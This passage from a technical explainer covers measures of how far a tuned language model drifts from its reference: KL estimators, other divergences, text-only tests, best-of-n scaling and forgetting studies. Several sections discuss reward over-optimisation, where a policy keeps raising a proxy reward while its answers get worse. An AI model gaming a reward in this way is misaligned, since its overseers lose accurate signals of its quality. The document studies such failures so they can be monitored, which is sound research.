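For one-token responses, a faulty sampler doesn't bias the estimate. Top-2 sampling in the example with A, B and C still gives 0.063, because the estimator includes C in the sum even though the sampler never produces it. Now suppose that one of the three tokens leads to a second position where the KL between the models is 1 nat, while the other two end the response. The table shows the value the estimator approaches for each source of responses.

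| Source of responses | Second position follows C | Second position follows A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact samples from π (true KL) | 0.263 | 0.513 |
| Top-2 sampling | 0.063 | 0.626 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.063 | 1.063 |
| Reference model | 0.163 | 0.663 |

Top-2 sampling misses three quarters of the drift if the second position follows C, because it never samples C. Greedy decoding gives twice the true value if the second position follows A, because it always picks A. All of these numbers look like reasonable KL divergences. In the first case, k1 would average −0.094, and the negative sign would reveal the error.

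Reweighting can correct for responses sampled from an older version of the policy, μ. Amini and colleagues multiply each response's sum of K_t by π(y|x)/μ(y|x), but these weights again vary widely. Because K_t does not depend on the next token, the weight at each position only has to cover the tokens before it, which reduces the variation somewhat. They also warn against a shortcut in PPO code, where the log-ratio often compares the older policy with the reference. Replacing that log-ratio with the KL between those two models gives a biased estimate, because it averages the next token over the older policy instead of the current one.

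Comparing logged values of k1 and the token-level estimate directly tests the sampler. If every token comes from π, ℓ_t − K_t has a mean of zero in every context, so the two estimates should differ only by noise. For top-2 sampling with one-token responses, k1 minus the token-level estimate averages −0.094 − 0.063 = −0.157. With 1,000 exact samples, the standard error would be about 0.012, so chance cannot explain the gap. Unlike the comparison of k3 with k1, this test uses only log-ratios, so it remains useful for heavily tuned models, where a faulty sampler may never push k1 below zero.

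## Which other measures of drift are available?

The estimators compared so far all estimate the reverse KL, and they require new responses from the tuned policy and probabilities from both models. Other measures work with existing text, or with a model whose interface returns only text. Their values are not interchangeable with the reverse KL. For the same two models, one measure can be close to its maximum while another is still growing.

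### Forward KL on the reference's responses

The forward KL is the mean of −ℓ over responses from the reference policy, where ℓ is the log-ratio of a response. *The Importance of Online Data* points out that only the reverse KL requires new samples from the tuned policy. To estimate the forward KL, a developer can generate the reference's responses once, store them with the reference's scores, and rescore them with just the tuned policy at each checkpoint. Rescoring stored responses in this way would be a mistake for the reverse KL.

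The forward KL ranges from zero to infinity, but a sample average can fall below zero by chance, within the same e^(−t) limit as k1. The second model must keep its full vocabulary. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) note in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* that top-k and top-p decoding give some strings zero probability, which makes the forward KL infinite. The measure therefore suits the tuned policy but not the policy as deployed with top-k or top-p decoding.

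For a DPO policy, the forward KL can be arbitrarily large even when training seems to have gone well. The proof in *The Importance of Online Data* assumes that the implicit reward, up to a constant, has a small mean squared error over the reference's responses. Suppose the reference gives one response probability 1/n⁴, and the implicit reward is too high by n for that response and exactly right for every other. The mean squared error is n²/n⁴ = 1/n², which shrinks as n grows. But the policy is proportional to π_ref · e^(reward/β), so the error multiplies that response's weight by e^(n/β). This increases the normalising constant, which lowers the probability of every other response, and the forward KL grows roughly as n/β − 4 · log n.

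With n = 10, β = 0.1 and a true reward of zero everywhere, the response has a reference probability of one in 10,000 and the mean squared error is only 0.01. The forward KL is 90.8 nats. The reverse KL of the same policy is 9.2 nats, because the policy gives this response almost every time and log 10,000 is 9.2. A dataset of 1,000 preference pairs sampled from the reference would have an 82% chance of not containing the response, in which case nothing in the DPO loss would correct the error directly.

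The paper's remedy, HyPO, adds a reverse KL penalty on fresh samples to the DPO loss. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens, HyPO lowered the reverse KL from 44.9 to 27.1 nats. Other methods add a forward KL penalty instead, which avoids sampling from the policy during training.

### Token-level KL on fixed texts

A developer can also choose a set of texts, run both models over them, and average the KL between the two next-token distributions:

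D_fixed = (1/N) · Σ_t KL( π(·|h_t) ‖ π_ref(·|h_t) ),

where the sum runs over all N positions in the texts. This requires the full distributions from both models but no sampling. The result is never negative, apart from rounding, and has no upper limit.

Its main advantage is that checkpoints can be compared text by text, as in the paired comparisons on shared prompts. If the values for two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9 across texts, the variance of their difference is a tenth of what it would be if each checkpoint were measured on a separate set of texts.

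The disadvantage is that the fixed texts may not include the contexts that the tuned policy now reaches. Suppose that tuning raises the probability of opening with an apology from 1% to 90%, and that the two models differ by 0.1 nats per token for the 200 tokens after an apology and agree everywhere else. The reverse KL is 3.8 nats for the opening plus 0.9 · 20 = 18 nats for what follows. On fixed texts without apologies, the sum over positions is only 3.8 nats per text. Training could double the difference after an apology without changing this figure.

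If the texts are sampled from the reference and the KL at each position has π_ref as its first argument, the sum of these KLs over a response estimates the forward KL, by the chain rule. Other combinations of text source and KL direction can be useful for monitoring, but they do not estimate a KL between the two response distributions.

### Scoring each model's own completions

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) computes KL at each token, in a direction that depends on which model generated the text. It uses KL(π_ref‖π) on completions from the original model and KL(π‖π_ref) on completions from the trained model. Each KL is therefore computed on contexts from the model in its first argument, as the chain rule requires.

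This measurement was applied to Gemma-3-12B-IT after reinforcement learning to reduce factual errors. The rewards came from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. This was not preference tuning, but the measurement works the same way. A separate model had marked which claims in each completion were factually supported. The table gives the mean KL in nats per token.

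| Source of completions | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0127 | 0.0166 |
| Trained model | 0.0151 | 0.0187 |

Prasad and colleagues wanted training to change the model mainly where it makes things up, and they interpret the result as evidence that it did. They report a difference of 10–20% in the main text, but these means imply 31% on the original model's completions and 24% on the trained model's. The difference could also arise because a model is probably less certain when it invents a detail, and any kind of training can shift uncertain predictions more easily. Comparing supported and unsupported tokens with similar entropy would help separate the two explanations.

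The figures average over the selected tokens within each completion, then over completions. They show where the models differ, but multiplying them by a response's length does not give that response's KL.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with an equal mixture of the two, m = (π + π_ref)/2:

JS = ½ · KL(π‖m) + ½ · KL(π_ref‖m).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from π and π_ref to their equal mixture, m. It is symmetric and cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, because m gives every response at least half the probability that either model gives it. Estimating it requires sampling responses from both models and scoring every response under both. If ℓ is the log of a response's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref, a response from π contributes log [2/(1 + e^(−ℓ))], and one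 from π_ref contributes log [2/(1 + e^ℓ)]. The estimate is half the sum of the two averages, and like k1 it can be negative when the drift is small.

Amos also covers a generalised version with weights w for the reference and 1 − w for the tuned policy. When divided by w(1 − w), it approaches the forward KL as w goes to zero and the reverse KL as w goes to one. When the two models are nearly equal, it has the same cancellation problem as a KL sum, and the log-ratio between a model and the mixture can also round to zero.

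Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV = ½ · Σ_y |π(y|x) − π_ref(y|x)| = E[max(0, 1 − e^(−ℓ))],

where the mean runs over responses from π. It ranges from 0 to 1 and has a concrete meaning. If the total variation is 0.04, then no yes-or-no property of the responses, such as whether they contain a refusal, has changed in frequency by more than four percentage points. It is also easy to estimate. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error for M independent responses to a prompt is at most 0.5/√M. No term is negative, however, so a faulty sampler leaves no visible trace. In the three-response example the true value is 0.15, and top-2 sampling would give 0.0625.

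The next table compares these measures with two that have no upper limit. The first row uses the three-response example, and the other rows assume the Gaussian model.

| Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Chi-squared | Rényi, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.063 (example) | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 6.76 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 740,000 | 13.5 |
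| 20 | 0.691 | 0.998 | 2·10^17 | 40 |

For whole responses from heavily tuned models, the two bounded measures are nearly useless for comparing amounts of drift, because a policy at 20 nats and one at 70 would both have values close to the maximum. Total variation can also be large when the weights are identical. The BF16 mismatch between generation and scoring software, about one nat per 1,000-token response, corresponds to a total variation of 0.52.

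Computing either measure at each token avoids the saturation, but the per-token values do not add up to the value for the response, because neither measure has a chain rule like KL's.

### Chi-squared and Rényi divergences

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E[e^ℓ] − 1, with responses from π.

The chi-squared divergence gives much more weight than the reverse KL to rare responses with large probability ratios. Suppose tuning raises a response's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. The response adds 0.01 · log 100 = 0.046 to the reverse KL sum, but 0.01 · 100 = 1 to the chi-squared sum. This makes the chi-squared divergence useful for finding a small set of outputs that tuning has made much more likely.

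The same sensitivity makes χ²(π‖π_ref) very hard to estimate. At the film-review model's KL of 6.76 nats, the Gaussian model implies that half of E[e^ℓ] comes from responses with log-ratios above 20.3. Only about one response in 8,500 is that high, so an ordinary sample will give a value that is far too low. The reverse divergence, χ²(π_ref‖π), is the variance of π_ref/π under the tuned policy, which makes k3 noisy.

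The Rényi divergences form a family with a parameter α:

D_α(π‖π_ref) = log E[e^((α−1)ℓ)] / (α − 1), with responses from π.

The Rényi divergence D_α approaches the reverse KL as α approaches one. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). The logarithm makes the huge chi-squared values easier to read but doesn't correct for responses missing from the sample. As α goes to infinity, D_α approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio π/π_ref over all responses. Using the largest ratio in a sample can only underestimate this limit.

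*The Importance of Online Data* uses "coverage" to mean a limit on that largest ratio, and its performance guarantee for DPO depends on coverage. A small reverse KL does not ensure coverage. For example, a policy can have a reverse KL of about 1 nat and still produce, once in 100 generations, a response that is e^100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference.

### Half the variance of the log-ratio

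For nearly identical models, half the variance of ℓ approximates the KL in either direction. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, prove this when the log-ratio is small for every response, with an error of third order in the largest log-ratio. They monitor the variance in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The exact probability of a response is intractable for these models, so Yu, Xu and colleagues estimate a lower bound on its logarithm. Any error in the bound that is the same for all responses does not affect the variance. They describe the result as a local proxy for the KL, not an exact estimator.

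The variance of the log-ratio needs the same samples and scores as k1, but it depends only on relative scores. It is never negative and has no upper limit. In the three-response example, half the variance under the tuned policy is 0.069, close to the true KL of 0.063. In the likelihood displacement example, it is 0.41, while the reverse KL is 0.58. In the repeated film-review experiment, the single-response standard deviation is 3.32, so half the variance is 5.5 nats, while the measured KL was 6.69.

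Removing a shared constant can also hide the drift. In the earlier example, the policy shifts probability to a token that its top-2 sampler discards, so every generated token has the same log-ratio. All 53-token responses then have the same total log-ratio, and the variance of that total is zero even though the true KL is 3.3 nats.

The variance should come from responses to the same prompt, because differences in KL between prompts would inflate it. If the code divides each log-ratio by a fixed response length, as the diffusion-model training does, the variance shrinks by the square of that length. So for 256-token responses, half the logged variance has to be multiplied by 256² to give nats per response.

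### Predicting drift from the reference alone

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, estimate a KL without any tuned policy. They start from the ideal policy π_opt that also underlies DPO, which is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). Given n responses from the reference with rewards r_1, …, r_n, each response gets the weight

w_i = e^(r_i/β) / Σ_j e^(r_j/β),

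and their estimate of KL(π_opt‖π_ref) simplifies to

Σ_i w_i · log(n · w_i).

This is the KL between the weights and a uniform distribution over the n responses, so it always lies between 0 and log n. The upper limit is 6.9 nats with 1,000 responses per prompt and 9.2 nats with the 10,000 they used for their main results. They report that the estimator converges slowly when β is small. This is a worse problem than ordinary noise because an estimate near the log n ceiling can look stable while the true KL is much larger. Resampling the same n responses cannot reveal the problem, since every resample has the same ceiling.

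Before any training, a developer can use the method to estimate how far the ideal policy would drift at each β and how much reward it would gain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this gain equals β times the sum of the forward and reverse KL. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the gain is at most 2, so at β = 0.1 their sum cannot exceed 20 nats.

But the estimate does not use the trained policy's log-probabilities, so two policies trained with the same reward and β would get the same figure even if one had barely moved and the other had collapsed. The estimate applies to a trained policy only if its log-ratio equals r/β plus a constant for each prompt, which training does not usually achieve. In experiments on summarisation with a one-billion-parameter model and on safety with a seven-billion-parameter model, PPO, GRPO and DPO all obtained substantially less reward than the ideal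 policy at the same KL. Choosing the best of N sampled responses came close to the ideal, but required an N of almost 10,000 at the high end. For DPO, the comparison also depends on how well the separate reward model represents the preference data.

A developer who has both models can test the equality by comparing the measured reward gain with β times the sum of the two measured divergences. A clear mismatch shows that the policy is not the ideal one for that reward and β, but agreement does not prove that it is, because different policies can have the same averages.

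### Measures that need only text

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, drift has to be measured by comparing text sampled from both models, preferably for the same prompts. The samples must come from the decoding settings being studied, because these methods cannot correct for different ones. For example, samples drawn at temperature 0.7 describe the model only at that temperature.

**Clusters of embeddings.** MAUVE, a measure from 2021, was designed to compare generated text with human text. A pretrained language model turns each text into a vector, an algorithm groups the vectors from both sources into clusters, and the calculation uses only the share of each source's texts in each cluster. Let p and q be the two lists of shares, and let r = w·p + (1 − w)·q be a mixture of them. MAUVE plots e^(−s·KL(p‖r)) against e^(−s·KL(q‖r)) as w goes from 0 to 1 and takes the area under the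 curve. The score is 1 when the shares are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different. Scores are comparable only if they use the same scaling constant s, embeddings and clusters.

Clustering can only lower a KL, for the same reason that merging the tail tokens does. The KL between the text distributions splits into two parts:

KL(texts) = KL(clusters) + mean KL between the texts within a cluster.

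The cluster-based measure leaves out the second part, which cannot be negative. In the three-response example, putting B and C in one cluster lowers the reverse KL from 0.063 to 0.046. Putting A and C together lowers it to 0.006, because A lost probability and C gained it, and the two changes mostly cancel within a cluster.

That result applies to the true shares. Estimating the shares from a finite sample biases the measured KL upward, even for two identical models. With K well-filled clusters and n texts from each model, the excess is about (K − 1)/n nats, which is 0.1 for 500 clusters and 5,000 texts. An empty cluster can make the estimate infinite. A good control is to compare two separate samples from the reference model, which shows how large the estimate is when nothing has changed.

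What the clusters capture depends on the embeddings. Pimentel and colleagues found that MAUVE's agreement with human judgements of quality came from the clustering rather than from its particular divergence. They also found that reordering sentences noticeably changed the cluster assignments, while removing every article from a text had little effect on the scores. This insensitivity to surface features is a weakness when measuring drift, because the score might hardly change if a tuned model stopped using articles, even though any reader would notice.

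**Kernel two-sample tests** compare the two models' texts using a kernel k(y, y′), a function that scores the similarity of two texts, for example from their embeddings. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the average similarity within the tuned model's texts, plus the average within the reference's texts, minus twice the average between the two groups. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, it lies between 0 and 2. The usual unbiased estimate can be negative, as k1 can. If the kernel is 1 for identical responses and 0 otherwise, the true value in the three-response example is 0.035, but a sample of A and B from the tuned model and A and C from the reference gives an estimate of −0.5.

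To obtain a p-value, the code shuffles the model labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the real one. When there are several responses per prompt, it should shuffle labels only among responses to the same prompt. A small p-value is evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that the difference is important, because with enough text and a suitable kernel the test will detect a difference for almost any tuned model.

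**Classifiers.** A third approach is to train a classifier to tell the two models' responses apart and test it on new prompts. With equal numbers of responses from each model, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, so an expected accuracy of a implies a TV of at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 90% therefore implies a TV of at least 0.80, subject to sampling error in the test. If the classifier is right 90% of the time for each model, its verdicts also sort the responses into two clusters, and the KL between the models' distributions over those clusters is 1.76 nats, which is a lower bound on the reverse KL.

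These are lower bounds, and a weak classifier can miss a large drift. Even the best possible classifier loses information. For a drift of 6.76 nats, its accuracy under the Gaussian model is 97%, which gives a bound of only about 3.2 nats in the two-cluster calculation. High accuracy can also have a trivial cause, such as a different length limit or a stray formatting token, so it helps to check which features the classifier uses.

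Simpler measures, such as win rates and claim counts, can miss a change in the model's text. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare 999 pairs of completions, each with one from their trained model and one from the original. It chose the trained model's completion in 50.9% of pairs, which is within sampling error of an even split. The number of factual claims per completion was also almost the same, at 63.4 and 63.6. Yet the trained model made about 10% fewer unsupported claims, and the token-level KL was above zero. A judge can have no overall preference between two models even when they write quite different text.

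### Matching the measure to the question

| Measure | Question it answers | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | How unusual is the tuned policy's text for the reference? | Fresh responses from π, scores from both models |
| Forward KL | How unlikely has the reference's text become? | Stored responses from π_ref, scores from both models |
| Token-level KL on fixed texts | Do predictions on these texts differ more at one checkpoint than at another? | Any texts, full next-token distributions from both models |
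| Matched token-level KL | On which kinds of token do the models differ? | Completions and full distributions from both models |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | How distinguishable are two fairly similar models? | Responses and scores from both models |
| Total variation | By how much can the frequency of any property have changed? | Responses from π, scores from both models |
| Chi-squared, Rényi | Has tuning strongly promoted a few rare responses? | Very many responses from π, scores from both models |
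| Half the variance of ℓ | How large is a small drift if the scores contain an unknown constant? | Several responses per prompt from π, relative scores from both models |
| Reward-weighted reference samples | How far would the ideal policy drift at this β? | Responses from π_ref and their rewards |
| Cluster-based divergence | Has the mix of content and style changed? | Text from both models, an embedding model |
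| Kernel two-sample test | Is there any detectable difference? | Text from both models, a similarity function |
| Classifier | How large must the difference be, at least? | Text from both models, enough for training and testing |

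## What does a drift number predict about the tuned model?

Within a single training method, the KL from the reference model predicts fairly well how much reward a policy has gained and when further tuning will start to hurt. It predicts lost abilities less well, and it cannot be used to identify which behaviour changed.

### The scale of a nat

Best-of-n sampling gives KL values a concrete scale. The method draws n responses from the reference, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The KL of the resulting policy from the reference is at most

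log n − (n − 1)/n.

Amini and colleagues' film-review model drifted 6.76 nats from its reference, about as far as a system that picks the best of 2,345 responses to every prompt.

The formula follows from ranking all responses by reward and letting u be the share of the reference's probability that lies at or below the chosen response. u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density n·u^(n−1) for the best of n draws. The KL between these two distributions is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], where E[log u] is −1/n.

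The derivation assumes that every response has negligible probability. The formula dates back to at least 2020, when it appeared in work by Stiennon and colleagues on summarisation, and many papers have treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound, assuming finitely many possible responses and no ties in reward. If the reference has just two equally likely responses, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The gap between the formula and the true KL is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference's most likely response. At n = 2,345, the formula is accurate to within 0.1 nats if no response has a probability above about one in 110 million. Long, open-ended answers may well meet this condition, but short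 factual ones will not.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected response beats a fresh reference response at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as scored by the reward model used for selection.

| n | Maximum KL (nats) | Maximum win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 2,345 | 6.76 | 99.96% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

Almost all the available wins require a KL of less than 4 nats. The DPO translation model mentioned earlier, with a KL of 174 nats, would correspond to an n of about 10^76. Much of a drift that large probably has little to do with choosing better responses.

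### Reward along a training run

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy can keep raising its score while its answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, so that they knew the true reward. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, and optimised a policy against each proxy using PPO or best-of-n.

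The gold reward rose at first and then fell. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data, and β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and confirmed it at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

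DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues tuned models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's outputs to the answers in the dataset. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for response length in the training objective changed the curve but did not remove the decline in win rate, and may have made it worse.

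Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the square root and add the amount of preference data. Suppose the rewards of the reference's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For any t > 0, a policy's gain in mean reward is at most

KL/t + t·σ²/2.

Setting t = √(2·KL)/σ gives the tightest bound, σ·√(2·KL). A drift of 6.76 nats can therefore raise the mean reward by at most 3.7 standard deviations, and doubling that limit would take four times the KL.

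The amount of preference data sets a second limit. In their model, the gain from M comparisons is at most σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Drift beyond about log(pM) nats therefore brings no further gain, and ten times as many comparisons extend the useful range by only 2.3 nats. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper bound stops rising at 13.3 nats, while their best construction stops improving at about 6.7, so the useful limit is known only to within a factor of two. In practice p is unknown, and a smaller p lowers both figures.

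They tested the relation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. A gain proportional to the square root of the smaller of log M and KL explained 97% to 99% of the variation. This supports Gao and colleagues' square-root rise and suggests that a KL budget should depend on the size of the dataset, because no single number of nats is safe for every dataset.

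Some developers have used the measured KL to adjust the penalty weight β during training. Lambert describes a controller from a 2019 paper on preference tuning that raises β when the measured KL is above a target and lowers it when the KL is below, by at most 2% per update. If the decoder makes the KL estimate negative, the controller lowers β by 2% at every update, leaving it at 13% of its original value after 100 updates. Lambert also notes that rewards from automatic checks, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the solution, are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models, so applying the curves above to that kind of training would require new measurements.

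### Equal drift, unequal quality

KL divergence doesn't measure the quality of a model's answers. Suppose half of the reference's answers to a question are good. A policy that gives good answers 90% of the time has a KL of 0.37 nats from the reference, and so does a policy that gives bad answers 90% of the time.

Differences between real methods are less extreme but still large. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. They advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later found that PPO, GRPO and DPO all earned much less reward than the ideal policy at the same KL, which supports this advice.

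A related argument is that the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself, is a better guard against over-optimisation than KL. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model over the reference's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's mean error over the tuned policy's responses is at most

ε · √(1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)).

KL gives no such guarantee in general. In the earlier example, a response with a reference probability of one in 10,000 had its reward overstated by 10, and ε was only 0.1. A policy that almost always gives this response has a KL of 9.2 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. The bound is then 0.1 · 100 = 10, which equals the error. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts 0.92 while the false reward adds 10, so the best policy under that penalty gives the response nearly every time. A chi-squared penalty with the same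 β would limit this response to about one generation in 200.

Reward errors may not have such extreme outliers, which would favour using KL. If the errors are normally distributed around zero over the reference's responses, the square-root bound applies to them as well, and the mean error is at most ε·√(2·KL), or 3.7ε at 6.76 nats. Under the Gaussian model, the chi-squared bound at the same drift is about 860ε, too loose to be useful. The choice between the bounds therefore depends on whether the reward model makes very large errors on responses that the reference rarely produces. Ordinary validation data can't settle this, because they seldom contain those responses.

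### Does KL predict forgetting?

Tuning can damage abilities that nobody meant to change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed that the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averaged over prompts from the new task, predicts this damage. Computing it requires no data from the old tasks.

Their strongest evidence comes from a small image classifier. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Across about 500 runs and checkpoints per training method, a quadratic function of the forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL explained 93%, total variation 80%, and measures of how far the weights had moved at most 58%. The relation between forward KL and forgetting held for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When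 they constructed training labels that solved the task with the smallest possible KL, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

For language models, the figure was 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They attribute the extra scatter to noise from "approximate KL and accuracy estimation" but do not say which KL estimator they used. Lambert's lecture quotes the 96% without mentioning that it comes from the image classifier. The only preference method in the language-model experiments was SimPO, a relative of DPO. Its pairs consisted of correct and incorrect answers to the science questions, so applying the result to tuning on human judgements is a further extrapolation.

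Later studies found a weaker connection. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured the same forward KL on 100 examples per run and found a correlation of 0.52 with the average drop in performance on other tasks. Reinforcement learning had both lower KL and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on the same task, as Shenfeld and colleagues would expect. Across tasks, however, a run with lower KL can forget more. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions had a KL of only 3.0 but lost 14 percentage points on other tasks. The same model trained with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles had a KL of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points.

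*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports correlations with drift that range from −0.55 to +0.54, depending on the model, the training documents and the ability tested. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and these results neither confirm nor refute the relation.

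The location of the measurement may explain some of the disagreement. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that KL on the new task can stand in for forgetting only if the new and old tasks are similar. They prove a bound for the KL on the old task, with responses from the model before tuning:

change in mean reward ≤ B · √(KL(π_ref‖π)/2),

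where B is the range of the reward and the KL is per response. If the reward is accuracy, so that B = 1, a KL of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the bound says nothing about most heavily tuned models.

A larger KL on the old tasks does not necessarily mean more forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared a supervised model with one that had received further reinforcement learning. The second model had the larger KL on the old tasks but retained more of its earlier abilities. It also kept 68% of the attention heads that the original model relied on for the trained task, compared with 52% for the supervised model. The study covers only one three-billion-parameter model, but its result is consistent with the bound, which gives a maximum for the damage and does not predict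 its actual size.

KL can still be a useful warning when the model and the kind of training stay the same. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that when safety-trained models were fine-tuned further on school mathematics, their safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew. Helpfulness dropped consistently at a KL of around 0.3 per token, and larger models were less affected. A threshold like this has to be found by testing the model in question, and testing its old abilities directly is often no harder than measuring the KL.

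Averaging benchmark scores can also hide losses, so *CFA* (2026) reports the largest relative drop on any single benchmark as well. For text-only models after reinforcement learning on one task, these drops range from 0.9% to 7.2%. Forgetting was much greater in models that also process images.

### What one average conceals

If tuning changes the frequency of a behaviour from a to b and leaves everything else in proportion, the KL is

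b · log(b/a) + (1 − b) · log[(1 − b)/(1 − a)].

Any other change can only add to the KL, so the formula gives the minimum KL needed to change the behaviour by that much. The table applies the formula to three behaviours and includes a change of wording for comparison.

| Change | KL if nothing else changes (nats) |
|---|---|
| Refusals of a harmful request fall from 95% to 5% | 2.65 |
| Harmful behaviour rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.0014 |
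| Harmful behaviour rises from 10^(−10) to 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Fifty choices between two equally likely wordings become fixed | 34.7 |

The change in the first row would be a serious failure of safety training. If harmful requests make up 1% of the evaluation prompts and the policy is otherwise unchanged, the average KL is only 0.027 nats. A tiny, harmless change on every prompt could produce the same average. The drift may also be concentrated in a few tokens. If it all occurs in the opening words of a 500-token response, it averages 0.005 nats per token.

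A reader might not notice the wording change, but it adds 50 · log 2 nats of KL, thirteen times as much as the loss of refusals. Gao and colleagues make the same point about reward, noting that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, while small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL.

Rare harmful behaviour is the hardest to predict from a drift number. A finite KL doesn't rule it out, because the KL would be infinite only if the behaviour's starting probability were exactly zero, and an ordinary language model's softmax gives every token some probability. Raising the behaviour's probability to 0.001 adds 0.0014 nats if it started at one in 10,000, and only 0.015 nats if it started at one in ten billion. Either amount would be hard to notice in a policy with a total drift of 6.76 nats.

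Even if this behaviour were the only change, k1 would need about 270,000 responses to measure the 0.0014 nats with a standard error of 10%. Looking for the behaviour directly takes far fewer responses, because 3,000 have a 95% chance of containing at least one instance. But this requires knowing what to look for and being able to recognise it reliably.

A KL as large as 6.76 nats would allow a policy to raise a behaviour from one in 10,000 responses to 79% of them. The film-review model learned to praise films, but its KL alone could not have ruled out a similar increase in a harmful behaviour.

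### What to report with the number

A drift number needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement: the direction of the KL, the unit, the reference model, the prompts, the decoding settings, the estimator, the number of samples and a confidence interval.

Here is an invented example of a complete report: "We estimate the reverse KL from the supervised checkpoint at 4.2 nats per response (95% interval 4.0 to 4.4). We used k1 on one response to each of 1,000 held-out chat prompts, sampled at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary, with at most 512 tokens per response. The same program scored both models in FP32."

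The mean can hide drift that is concentrated in some prompts or token positions, so it also helps to report the KL separately for important groups of prompts, such as harmful requests, and to plot it by token position. An evaluator who has several responses per prompt, or uses the exact token-level estimator, can list the prompts with the largest drift and read the responses to them.
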